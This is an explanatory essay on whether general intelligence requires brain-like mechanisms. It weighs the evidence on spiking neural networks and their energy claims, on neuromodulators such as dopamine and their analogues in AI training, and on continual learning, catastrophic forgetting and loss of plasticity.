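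Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's energy efficiency by letting spikes, or similar events, drive the computation. A neuron that doesn't spike triggers no computation in the neurons it connects to. And because the signal is either 0 or 1, the chip can add a weight or skip it instead of multiplying by it. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses typical figures for chips made with an older, 45-nanometre process. On those chips, multiplying and adding 16-bit numbers takes 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), the same step with 8-bit integers takes 0.23, and an 8-bit addition alone takes 0.03.

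However, arithmetic often uses less energy than moving data. On chips of that generation, fetching one 32-bit number from separate memory takes roughly 640 picojoules, hundreds of times as much as any of those operations. The larger saving comes from moving less data, which does not require spikes. IBM's NorthPole chip, which Dharmendra Modha and colleagues described in 2023, keeps its memory beside its processors, as the brain does, but communicates with ordinary numbers instead of the spikes used by IBM's earlier brain-inspired chip, TrueNorth. On a standard image-recognition task, NorthPole processed about 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics processor (GPU) made with comparable technology.

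Brains probably use spikes mainly to carry signals over distance rather than to compute. A graded voltage fades within a few millimetres along a thin nerve fibre, while a spike renews itself as it travels and arrives at full strength. In the retina, the light-sensing cells signal over tiny distances with graded voltages, and the cells whose fibres run to the brain use spikes. Chips solve the same problem by refreshing digital signals along the wire.

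### Training a network that spikes

Ordinary networks are trained by calculating how a small change in each weight would change the error. Spikes make this difficult because a neuron's output stays at 0 until its input reaches a threshold, then jumps to 1. Just below the threshold, a slightly larger weight doesn't change the output. The slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite, so it can't be used to work out how to adjust the weights.

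One remedy is the surrogate gradient. The network fires real spikes when it runs, but the training algorithm calculates the weight changes as though the jump were a smooth slope. The other remedy is to train an ordinary network and then convert it, replacing each unit with a spiking neuron whose spike count approximates the unit's output. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), conversion preserves accuracy but usually needs many time steps, which makes the network slower. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversion also raises energy use, and that training with surrogate gradients takes a lot of computing resources.

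Recent models shorten the process by changing what a spike means. To send the number 13 as a count, a neuron must fire 13 times. In binary, 13 is 1101, so a neuron can send it in four steps, firing in the steps worth 8, 4 and 1 but not in the step worth 2. The receiver adds the values of the steps that had spikes to get 13. This is efficient, but the spikes are now the binary digits of a number that an ordinary chip would process all at once.

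### Spiking language models

The first fully spiking generative language model, SpikeGPT, appeared in 2023 with versions of 46 million and 216 million parameters (weights). SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its partners, has versions of 7 billion and 76 billion. Pan and colleagues converted both from an ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, using about 2% of the training data that a new model would need. Without spikes, the smaller version scored 65.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, against Qwen's 74.2, and the larger scored 73.6 against 75.3. Adding spikes and rounding the weights to 8 bits lowered scores by roughly another one to two points on average. The claim that the 7-billion version starts answering a four-million-token input more than 100 times sooner than Qwen rests on an extrapolation, and the speedup comes from a form of attention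 that needs less computation.

Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpikingBrain2.0*, converted a newer Qwen model and separated the loss due to conversion from the loss due to spiking more clearly. Over eight benchmarks, the original averaged 65.9, the converted model 63.9 and its spiking version 63.5, so spikes accounted for little of the drop. The gap was much wider on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, where the reasoning version of the converted model scored 33% against 77% for its Qwen counterpart. Further training raised its score only to 47%.

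Three other groups of models appeared in 2026. Xu and colleagues applied their spiking method, SDLLM, to LLaMA and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) describes smaller models that learned from an ordinary one, and *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) describes WD-Spikingformer, with 1 billion parameters. Their tests differ, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

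| Model | Parameters | Spiking score against ordinary score | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain | 7 billion | 68.8 against 70.0 (same model without spikes) | 6.8 times less energy than 8-bit arithmetic |
| SpikingBrain2.0 | 5 billion | 63.5 against 65.9 (Qwen3-4B) | About half the power of an 8-bit circuit |
| SDLLM | 7 to 14 billion | About level with 4-bit versions of ordinary models | Up to 13 times less energy than a 4-bit model |
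| BiSpikCLM | 0.125 to 1.3 billion | Over 93% of the ordinary model's accuracy | 13 times less energy, at the smallest size |
| WD-Spikingformer | 1 billion | 43.6 against 44.3 (Qwen-1.5B) | 5.9 times less energy |

The last row makes the spiking model look better than it is. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, WD-Spikingformer scored between 38% and 42%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

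None of the savings in the table comes from a language model running on a neuromorphic chip. The researchers mostly counted operations and multiplied by a standard energy figure for each, so the results depend heavily on the figures chosen. For SpikingBrain, Pan and colleagues multiplied an average of 1.13 spikes by 0.03 picojoules, the energy of an 8-bit addition. But a running total of thousands of weights does not fit in 8 bits. *Rethinking the Tradeoff Between Temporal Encoding and Nonlinear Computation* (2026) puts a 32-bit addition at 0.1 picojoules. If both SpikingBrain and the 8-bit design it is compared with use 32-bit additions, the saving shrinks from 6.8 times to less than three. The estimate also assumes ideal hardware, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. Only 18.4% of the model's channels stayed completely silent, and a chip could skip fetching weights only for those.

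The SpikingBrain2.0 figure was produced more carefully, because the researchers designed a circuit and simulated it with real network inputs. At the same clock speed, the circuit drew 317 milliwatts, compared with 593 for an 8-bit design. But power is energy per second, and the spiking circuit takes in each number one bit at a time, so it saves energy in the same proportion only if both circuits finish the same work in the same time. The figure has also not been confirmed on a physical chip. *The Sparsity Ceiling* (2026), a study of when spiking networks can save energy, lists the same weakness among its limitations, because its estimate has not been confirmed by measurements on real neuromorphic chips.

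Most of these models also cannot be used to test whether spikes add any ability, because they start as copies of ordinary networks. The basic spiking model in *Matterhorn* (2026), for example, is a bit-for-bit conversion of an ordinary low-precision network, and both average 85.87 on a set of language-understanding tests. Because the ordinary network produces identical outputs without spikes, spikes cannot be the source of the spiking model's abilities.

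A fairer test is to train both kinds of network from scratch. Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, trained a spiking network, an ordinary network of the same design, and a transformer on the same data and computing budgets. They measured loss in nats, where lower means better prediction of the next token. Spikes added 0.34 nats to the loss at the smallest budget, 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, and 0.23 at the largest, 10¹⁹. A difference of 0.23 nats means the spiking network gave the correct next token about 20% less probability on average. The spiking network did slightly worse than the ordinary one even with more than three times the computing budget, and the transformer did better than the spiking network with a tenth of the budget.

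The penalty shrank by about 0.075 nats for each tenfold increase in computing. If that continued, it would reach zero near 10²² operations, but Saunders and colleagues caution that nobody has tested the trend at larger scales, and they ran each non-spiking configuration only once. The share of neurons firing in their spiking networks also rose towards 36% as the networks learned, whereas, according to Overmann, at least 99% of the neurons in a biological code are silent at any moment.

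### Do binary spikes still make sense?

Neuroscientists and engineers at an August 2025 workshop concluded that sparsity is crucial but that a spike need not be binary, Fellous and colleagues report in *NeuroAI and Beyond*. A spike can be a packet of several bits that a unit sends only when it has something to send. This keeps the benefit of sparsity without encoding each number as a series of pulses. Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi 2 already supports such graded spikes. Xu and colleagues cite work that ran language models on several Loihi 2 chips with up to ten times less energy than small GPUs, and the units in those models exchanged 16-bit values.

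The participants were unsure whether even sparse, event-driven signalling will prove the best approach. Large models need so much memory that they depend on DRAM, the main memory in ordinary computers, because the faster SRAM that neuromorphic chips tend to use costs more than 20 times as much per bit. DRAM works best when a chip reads long runs of data in a predictable order, but neurons that fire at unpredictable moments disrupt that order. Fellous and colleagues conclude that updating a network layer by layer, on a fixed schedule, may remain the best compromise between cost, speed and efficiency.

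The claim that general intelligence needs the spiking mechanism itself therefore looks untenable. Non-spiking units can imitate a detailed simulation of a cortical neuron, and a non-spiking network can produce exactly the same outputs as a spiking one. The claim that general intelligence needs the functions spikes provide is not much stronger. The two most plausible functions are precise timing and sending signals only when there is something to transmit. A computer can store timing as a number, and data packets can also be sent only when needed.

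In practice, a robot or a pair of smart glasses that must think on a few watts may need sparse, event-driven hardware, though not necessarily binary spikes. For a system in a data centre, the estimates suggest that spikes might cut the energy used for arithmetic by a factor of two to thirteen, although the training experiments suggest that they currently make learning more expensive. Savings of that size affect who can afford to run AGI and how widely, but they are too small to determine whether anyone can build it.

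The evidence has one gap. SpikingBrain's designers removed the voltage leak from its neurons because the leak made large models unstable and hard to train, so the spikes have no timing in the biological sense. If a spiking network with real timing learned some cognitive task from far less data than an ordinary network using the same amount of computation, that would be a reason to reconsider whether general intelligence needs spikes.

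## Does general intelligence need neuromodulation?

Neuromodulators such as dopamine tend to affect a whole region of the brain at once rather than carry signals between particular neurons. Avery and Krichmar (2017), in *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, estimate that the clusters that release them contain tens of thousands of cells in humans, out of roughly 86 billion neurons. The argument that general intelligence needs neuromodulation is stronger than the argument that it needs spikes, because it concerns how a system selects what to learn.

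### What the four main modulators do

A neuromodulator's effect on a neuron's excitability (how readily it fires) and plasticity (how readily its synapses change) depends on which type of receptor on the cell detects it. In the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions, dopamine excites cells with D1 receptors and inhibits cells with D2 receptors.

Noradrenaline comes mostly from a small nucleus in the brainstem, the locus coeruleus. Its cells fire in bursts when something surprising or relevant to the current task happens. Attention and short-term memory work best at a moderate level of noradrenaline. Acetylcholine strengthens signals from the senses relative to signals already circulating in the cortex. Avery and Krichmar describe a theory in which high acetylcholine helps the hippocampus store new memories while an animal is awake, and low acetylcholine during deep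 sleep helps it consolidate them. Serotonin affects patience and the avoidance of harm. In one experiment, rats waited longer for food when their serotonin neurons were more active.

Dopamine is the best understood of the four, largely because its activity fits an equation.

### Dopamine and reward prediction error

Suppose an animal in situation s expects a total future reward V(s), with each step of delay reducing a reward's value by a factor γ between 0 and 1. It then receives a reward r and finds itself in a new situation s′. The temporal-difference error is

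δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

The first two terms are what the animal now has and what it now expects, and the last is what it expected a moment ago. A positive δ means things have gone better than expected.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this equation with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. A monkey learned to touch a lever when a light came on, and received a drop of fruit juice. For simplicity, assume that the juice is worth 1, that γ is 1, and that the monkey expects nothing before the light or after the juice.

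| Case | δ | What the neurons did |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice, before learning | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Fired a burst just after the juice |
| Predicted juice, after learning | At the light: 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. At the juice: 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | Fired a burst at the light and did not respond to the juice |
| Predicted juice that never came | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Fell below their usual firing rate when the juice was due |

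In the third case, firing dropped more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to trigger the drop, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of when the juice should arrive. These responses appeared in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons.

Dopamine probably signals more than prediction error. Avery and Krichmar point out that dopamine neurons also respond to new or striking events that bring no reward, and some responses seem too fast to depend on a prediction from the front of the cortex. But the algorithm's history matters more for the necessity argument. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced it in the early 1980s, drawing on studies of animal learning, and in 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM used it to train a strong backgammon program. Software was therefore performing dopamine's best-understood function before anyone had found that function in a brain.

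### The three-factor learning rule

In the classic account of learning, a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. A synapse following this rule would learn every coincidence, important or not. It also could not learn from rewards, which usually arrive seconds after the brief spikes that led to them.

Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, review evidence for a rule that solves both problems. Joint activity does not change the synapse directly but leaves a temporary chemical flag there, called an eligibility trace. The trace e fades unless a third factor, the modulator M, arrives in time. The rate at which the synapse's strength w changes is

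dw/dt = e × M.

If M is zero, nothing changes. If M is negative, a flagged synapse weakens. In experiments, the window for dopamine is about one second. When the monkey gets unexpected juice, dopamine reaches a huge number of synapses, but it strengthens only those that were active as the monkey reached for the lever.

When M is the prediction error, the rule also explains a result from animal learning. If a rat learns that a light predicts food, and an experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so δ is zero and no synapse changes.

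### The argument for necessity

A general learner meets far more information than it can usefully store, and most of it is noise. It has to decide what matters, what to learn and when to learn it. In *Neurotransmitters as a Missing Dimension in Artificial Neural Networks*, Li, Milling and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary neural networks make none of these decisions. Training applies the same update rule to every weight and continues as long as there is an error to reduce. The paper proposes modulation as a third dimension of learning, alongside neural activity and plasticity. Chiel and colleagues make the related point that an item's influence on a trained network depends on how often it occurs in the data, rather than on how much it matters.

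Doya (1999), in *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, offered a sharper version. Learning robots of the time worked only in laboratories, because a human expert had to tune their learning settings for each task, while even very simple animals adjust to new surroundings without help. Doya proposed that the four modulators are how brains tune themselves, and developed the idea in a 2002 paper. Each modulator corresponds to a quantity in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards:

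- Dopamine signals the prediction error, δ.
- Serotonin sets the discount factor, γ. With γ at 0.9, a reward 50 steps away keeps about 0.5% of its value; with γ at 0.99, it keeps about 60%.
- Noradrenaline sets the inverse temperature, β, which controls how random choices are. Given options worth 1 and 0, a learner picks the better one 73% of the time if β is 1, and 99% of the time if β is 5.
- Acetylcholine sets the learning rate, α, which controls how far each error shifts the learner's expectations.

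Drug studies partly support this scheme. *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu et al., 2025) pooled 107 placebo-controlled studies of healthy volunteers. Raising serotonin made people more willing to wait for larger rewards, as Doya's scheme predicts, by about 0.35 standard deviations. It also improved learning from punishment by 0.32 standard deviations. Raising dopamine improved learning from reward by 0.26, enough to move an average person to about the 60th percentile, but that result depended on assuming that low doses of some dopamine drugs have the opposite effect to high doses.

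Other findings do not fit the scheme. *Computational psychopharmacology* reports that a drug that blocks D2 dopamine receptors changed β in volunteers but not the learning rate, although the scheme assigns β to noradrenaline. Other models link the learning rate to noradrenaline or serotonin instead of acetylcholine. So the modulators probably don't map neatly onto four settings. Even if they did, the scheme would favour functional necessity over mechanism necessity, because it describes the modulators as setting numbers, which a computer can store and adjust.

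### What people lose when a modulator runs low

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, particularly those that supply the part of the striatum involved in movement. By most estimates, patients have lost around half or more of these cells by the time the disease affects their movement. Early on, they move slowly and struggle to start actions, but most can still hold a conversation, reason and do skilled work.

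Parkinson's disease impairs learning in a specific way. In 1996 Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Larry Squire asked patients to forecast rain or sunshine from cards that were loosely linked to the weather. Healthy people gradually improve at this task without being able to explain how. People with Parkinson's did not improve, though they remembered the session normally, while people with amnesia improved but remembered little about it. In 2004 Michael Frank, Lauren Seeberger and Randall O'Reilly found that Parkinson's patients off medication learned better from bad outcomes than from good ones, and that medication to restore dopamine reversed this. The prediction-error theory predicts roughly this pattern, since low dopamine resembles a permanently negative prediction error (δ).

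A more complete loss of dopamine is much worse. Mice that cannot make it barely move or eat, and they starve within weeks unless researchers treat them. Yet they still prefer sugar water to plain water. Avery and Krichmar cite such evidence for the view that dopamine depletion mainly impairs performance and leaves learning intact. On this view, dopamine motivates the animal to act on what it knows.

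Researchers can temporarily lower people's serotonin with a drink that lacks tryptophan, which the body needs to make serotonin. Volunteers become more likely to take a small reward now over a larger one later, and to reject monetary offers in a bargaining game. A few people are born without the enzyme that makes noradrenaline, which amounts to an almost complete ablation. Marieke Jepma and colleagues tested five of them in 2011 and found no substantial difference from healthy people on a wide range of cognitive tasks, except for one problem with rapid shifts of attention when the patients were off medication.

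This is good evidence that human intelligence does not need noradrenaline itself, but weaker evidence that it does not need the function noradrenaline normally serves. Other modulators may have taken over that function, just as the rest of the brain seems to compensate in people born without a cerebellum. No one has observed a person without all four modulators, and such a person probably could not stay awake. The milder losses mostly impair motivation, patience and particular kinds of learning, and leave much reasoning intact.

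### Building modulated networks

The best-known machine ablation of a modulator comes from Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*. Each connection in their networks had a fixed weight and a plastic part that changed while the network was working. The change was

M × (activity of the sending unit) × (activity of the receiving unit),

and the network itself calculated M. Ordinary training set the fixed weights, the plasticity of each connection and the way the network produced M, so the network learned when to learn.

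In the first test, one of four random patterns was secretly the target. The network received two patterns at a time, indicated whether the target was among them, and got a reward of 1 or −1. It had about 15 trials to identify the target. Networks with modulated plasticity learned to do this, but networks with unmodulated plasticity or no plasticity failed. Modulated networks also did better at finding a hidden reward in a small maze.

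The gains on language were much smaller. The researchers used LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before transformers, and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Modulation cut perplexity by about 1.7% in both networks tested, from 104.26 to 102.48 in one with 4.8 million parameters and from 62.48 to 61.44 in one with 24.2 million. In the smaller network, plasticity without modulation produced only about a quarter of the gain.

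The first result is weaker evidence that neuromodulation is necessary than it looks, because the networks that failed had only 200 recurrent units and a very limited memory. A transformer could keep all 15 trials in its context and compare them directly.

The same weakness is easier to see in a later experiment, *SpikePropamine* (Schmidgall, Ashkanazy and colleagues, 2021), which added modulated plasticity to spiking networks. In a task based on a rodent maze, the network received a series of signals on its left and right, waited, and then had to turn towards the side with more of them. Networks with fixed weights failed, plastic networks succeeded, and modulated ones learned about 50 training rounds sooner than unmodulated ones. But the networks that failed had no recurrent connections, and earlier researchers had already solved the task with recurrent spiking networks, which can hold the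 count in their activity. On a second task, making a simulated robot run, the modulated and unmodulated networks learned about equally well.

In these experiments, modulation was one way to give a small network memory, and it helped only modestly when the network already had another form of memory. These results are weak evidence that general intelligence needs neuromodulation even in practice, although all the networks were far smaller than current language models.

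### A dopamine-like signal in language models

Large language models seem to develop something similar to a prediction error without being designed to. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small separate network to predict whether a model's final answer to a problem would be right, using the model's internal numbers as it worked. The network needed less than 1% of those numbers, which the researchers called value neurons. Another small set, which they called dopamine neurons by analogy, tracked how much each new paragraph of reasoning raised or lowered the chance of success, which is a form of δ. In one example, the activity of one of these neurons dropped when the model made a logical mistake.

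They then set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in a model with 7 billion parameters, one layer at a time. Its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, while zeroing random neurons left it at 74.6%. Zeroing value neurons in one layer hardly affected factual recall. They also used the dopamine neurons to choose among four versions of each reasoning step. This gave an average accuracy of 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random.

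Xu and colleagues regard the zeroing experiments as preliminary, partly because value neurons may overlap with unusually large numbers in the network, which would be damaging to remove for other reasons. The comparison with dopamine is also incomplete, because the model's weights are fixed while it is answering, so the signal cannot control lasting learning as dopamine does. Even so, the experiments suggest that a network may develop an internal estimate of how well it is doing simply by learning to solve problems.

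### Reinforcement learning and other functional equivalents

Reward training for language models already has the form of a three-factor rule. In a common method, the model attempts a problem several times and software scores the answers. Call the average score b, the expected reward. For an answer with score r, each weight changes in proportion to

(r − b) × g,

where g is the change in that weight that would make the answer more likely. The single number r − b corresponds to the modulator, and g to the eligibility trace. If the model solves a problem three times in four, b is 0.75, so a correct answer counts as 0.25 and a wrong one as −0.75. If it solves the problem every time, r − b is zero and it learns nothing more from it, like the rat with the sound.

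This weakens the claim that standard training has no control over what the model learns. People choose the problems and the scoring, so the control comes from outside the model, but it still depends on what the model already knows.

Li and colleagues match other modulators to existing techniques and regard the matches as coarse:

| Function | In the brain | Usual counterpart in AI | Main difference |
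|---|---|---|---|
| Signal that an outcome was better or worse than expected | Dopamine | Reward minus expected reward | People define the reward |
| Adjust how fast to learn | Acetylcholine, noradrenaline | Learning-rate schedules | The schedule usually follows a formula set in advance |
| Select which signals get through | Acetylcholine and others | Gating and attention | Training fixes the method of selection |
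| Damp sudden changes | Serotonin | Gradient clipping, a cap on the size of each update | It works only during training |

The complaint is fair for schedules and clipping, but much less so for gating and attention. Training fixes the weights that control attention, but the model recalculates what to attend to at every token, so a word that was irrelevant at one token can become the most important one at the next.

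A network with fixed weights can also adjust its learning rate. Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained recurrent networks with rewards and then froze the weights. The networks still learned new tasks, entirely through changes in their activity. In one simulation, published in 2018, the frozen network learned faster when payoffs changed often than when they were stable, much as people do. Nobody had tuned its learning rate for each situation, so Doya's contrast between animals and machines no longer holds in general.

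Engineers can also build the missing adjustments directly. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (Lee, Liebana Garcia and colleagues, 2024) bases a learning algorithm on theories of acetylcholine and noradrenaline and tests it on a gambling task whose odds change. *ZenBrain* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents with four software channels named after the four modulators. The noradrenaline channel sets the learning rate, and the serotonin channel sets how patiently the system consolidates memories. Designs like these are possible, so the biological mechanism itself is not necessary. It is uncertain how much they would help a large model that already has attention, a long context and reward training.

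### Drives that come from within

Deciding what counts as a reward is the function of neuromodulation with the weakest equivalent in artificial systems. Schultz and colleagues note that "design goals" determine rewards and punishments in engineered systems. An animal's rewards depend on its own condition, so water is much more rewarding to a thirsty monkey than to one that has just drunk. Chiel and colleagues add that pain, pleasure and emotion reflect an organism's overall internal state. A language model has no comparable condition to maintain, and its training rewards reflect what its developers want.

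Some artificial systems have partial equivalents of neuromodulation. Reinforcement-learning researchers sometimes reward a program for reaching situations it cannot yet predict, which produces something like curiosity. Avery and Krichmar describe a robot with simulated dopamine and serotonin. A bright light raised its serotonin level and sent it to the walls or its charging station, while high dopamine made it explore the middle of the room. When the researchers disabled the part of its network that calmed the serotonin system, the robot stayed withdrawn after a scare. These drives came from the robot's internal state, but its designers had chosen what would frighten it, as evolution arguably did for animals.

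Whether AGI needs such drives depends on how AGI is defined. If intelligence means adapting in order to survive, a system needs some internal measure of how it is doing, though a battery gauge that makes returning to the charger more valuable when power is low might be enough. If AGI means doing the full range of cognitive work, most of its goals can come from other people, as they do in most jobs. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives innate drives a larger role, as part of a broader claim about the brain's learning algorithm.

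The hardest case for a system without drives is work whose goal nobody has specified, such as choosing a research question worth several years of effort. Curiosity and boredom help a person choose, while a language model has to rely on judgments it absorbed from human writing and on whatever its training rewarded. If models kept choosing poor questions while solving the ones people gave them, that would be evidence that drives do something these substitutes do not.

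## Must a generally intelligent system keep changing its own connections?

Neuromodulators help a brain select which experiences should change its synapses. A language model in ordinary use makes no such selection, because its weights stay fixed after training. Many researchers and some leaders of AI companies see this as a serious gap between current AI and human intelligence. In April 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, named continual learning as one of the obstacles to AGI, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026).

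### The case for learning without a break

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, thinks the phrase "continual learning" should be unnecessary. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that "all learning is continual" because minds act and learn at the same time. On this view, a system that learns during training and then stops is the odd case. Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from experience. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines Sutton's design, in which every component keeps learning and each weight has its own learning rate, which the system also learns.

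Sutton and Javed's main premise, the "big world hypothesis", is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and has to keep updating that approximation as its circumstances change.

A system that keeps adjusting itself can predict better than the best fixed one. Suppose a robot crosses a floor whose tiles come in alternating runs of 100 black (0) and 100 white (1), and it must predict the colour of each next tile. Its only memory is one number, w, which is also its prediction. The best fixed value of w is 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. If the robot instead moves w halfway towards the colour of each tile it crosses, its squared errors after a change of colour are 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and so on. These add up to about 1.33, so the average over 100 tiles is 0.013, almost twenty times lower than with the fixed value. Sutton,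 Anna Koop and David Silver made the same point with a similar black-and-white world in 2007.

But a robot whose weights never change can do just as well if it can see the tile it is standing on. It predicts that the next tile will match, is wrong once per run, and has an average error of 0.01. So something inside the robot must change with the world, but it could be the robot's activity or context rather than a weight. Sutton could reply that the robot had to get the copying rule from somewhere, and that in a big enough world it will keep meeting problems for which training supplied no rule.

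The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for the podcast and rated the models 5 out of 10 at tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking clips. Patel thinks the underlying problem is that they "don't get better over time the way a human would". Patel's human editors became very good by noticing small things, thinking about what the audience liked and adjusting how they worked.

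Patel compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker's music without having practiced. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become, yet written instructions are almost the only way users can teach a model.

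Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel something similar in October 2025. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison quotes him comparing an AI agent with an employee or intern. One reason Karpathy gave for not yet hiring such an agent was that it can't remember what you tell it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that reward training could work much as people learn on the job. People notice from a colleague's comment or from the result that something went well or badly, and they adjust. In Greenblatt's view, AI judges its own work less reliably than people do and learns less from each attempt, but both abilities are measurable and improving. Greenblatt also thought that most useful tasks were beyond the AI of 2025 because of other problems, such as getting confused partway through.

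Patel returned to the subject in a December 2025 essay, reposted by Grilo (2026) as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were spending heavily to build particular skills into their models before release, and Patel argued that this approach would be doomed if a machine that learns like a person were close. The spending does suggest that the companies did not expect such a machine very soon, but it could also make sense if one did arrive, because training a skill into a model once, at great expense, can be cheaper than having a million copies each learn it at work.

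None of these people argues that a machine needs synapses. Sutton claims that a function is necessary, and Patel's complaint is about what it takes to do a job. Even neuroscientists tend to describe the requirement as a computation. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (Zenke and Laborieux, 2024) calls continual learning crucial for intelligence and argues that each synapse must keep an internal record, over several time scales, that regulates how readily it changes. A program can keep such a record for each weight in an artificial neural network.

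### Why new training erases old skills

The obvious remedy is to let the model's weights change while it works, but this risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network's performance on earlier tasks collapses when it trains on a new one. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989.

Suppose a network has two weights and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A requires an output of 1 when both inputs are 1, and the weights (0.5, 0.5) achieve that. Task B requires an output of 0 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Training on B lowers w₁ to 0 but leaves w₂ at 0.5, because w₂ has no effect on the output when x₂ is 0. The network now gets B right, but its output on A has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The weights (0, 1) would solve both tasks, but training on B alone cannot find them because it never changes w₂.

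Stopping halfway, with w₁ at 0.25, leaves the network wrong on both tasks, with outputs of 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B. This is the stability-plasticity trade-off, in which making a network easier to change helps it learn new tasks but also makes it lose more of what it learned before.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual remedies. Replay mixes old examples into the new training; in the toy network, this leads to the weights (0, 1). Regularisation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Other methods reserve separate parts of the network for separate tasks, or remove the part of each update that would interfere with earlier ones.

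Language models also forget old knowledge as they learn new tasks. In one experiment that Hou and colleagues describe, domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as models trained on a series of new tasks, and the larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, declined more. In another, some of the knowledge that seemed lost was still there and could be recovered, and freezing the network's lower layers largely prevented the loss. In a third, researchers mixed a little of the original text into the new training data, and models of up to 10 billion parameters learned from the new text with almost no loss on the old. Forgetting is therefore a reason to update large models carefully, but it doesn't make updating impossible.

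### How brains protect old memories

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain manages the trade-off with two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus learns quickly and keeps similar events apart, while the cortex learns slowly and extracts what many experiences have in common. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays recent events to the cortex, which can absorb them gradually, mixed with older memories. Neuroscience News describes a study in mice in which certain hub cells in the hippocampus replayed waking patterns during sleep and kept the pathway to the cortex open.

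The brain may also protect memories inside individual neurons. The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) reports on a computer model of this by Sebastian Onasch and colleagues. According to SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), each excitatory neuron in the model has several dendritic branches. Context-dependent inhibitory signals let synapses on some branches change while protecting the rest. One neuron can therefore take part in several memories through different branches, and learning a new memory does not erase the others. The simulated circuit could recall a whole pattern from part of it, and it used sounds to tell apart ambiguous images.

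According to The Transmitter, nobody has yet confirmed by experiment that brains do this. But there is experimental evidence from mice that inhibition shifts the balance between flexibility and stability. Marcos (2026), in *Inhibitory tone in the dentate gyrus dynamically prioritizes memory flexibility or stability*, studied the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. Reducing inhibition there while mice had overlapping experiences helped them tell the experiences apart later, but made their memories more prone to interference. Increasing inhibition stabilised the memories, but the mice could no longer tell similar experiences apart. So brains seem to adjust the trade-off between flexibility and stability without escaping it.

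This research shows how hard the problem is, but it does not support the claim that general intelligence requires a specific biological mechanism. Onasch's circuit is a program, and engineering methods that reserve parts of a network for particular tasks already do something similar.

### When a network can no longer learn

A network can also have the opposite problem and gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Dohare, Hernandez Garcia and colleagues showed this with photographs from ImageNet in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in Nature in 2024. They trained a network to tell apart two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, using 600 images of each, then moved on to another pair, and so on for 2,000 tasks. They tested the network only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs could not explain a decline in accuracy.

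Accuracy with standard training fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear classifier achieves. In another test, a network that learned 100 image categories, five at a time, ended up about 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100. A simulated robot also got worse at walking when the friction under its feet kept changing.

One cause is that units become permanently inactive. The most common artificial unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative, and its weights can drift so far that it outputs zero for every input. Small changes to the weights then no longer affect the output, so training cannot reactivate the unit. Over a long series of tasks, more and more units reach this state, and the remaining ones become too similar to one another.

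Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to ordinary training. The algorithm scores each unit by how active it is and how strongly it influences the next layer, and periodically resets a few of the lowest-scoring units. A reset unit gets random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so it does not affect the network's output at first. It cannot be replaced again until it has had time to become useful. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn.

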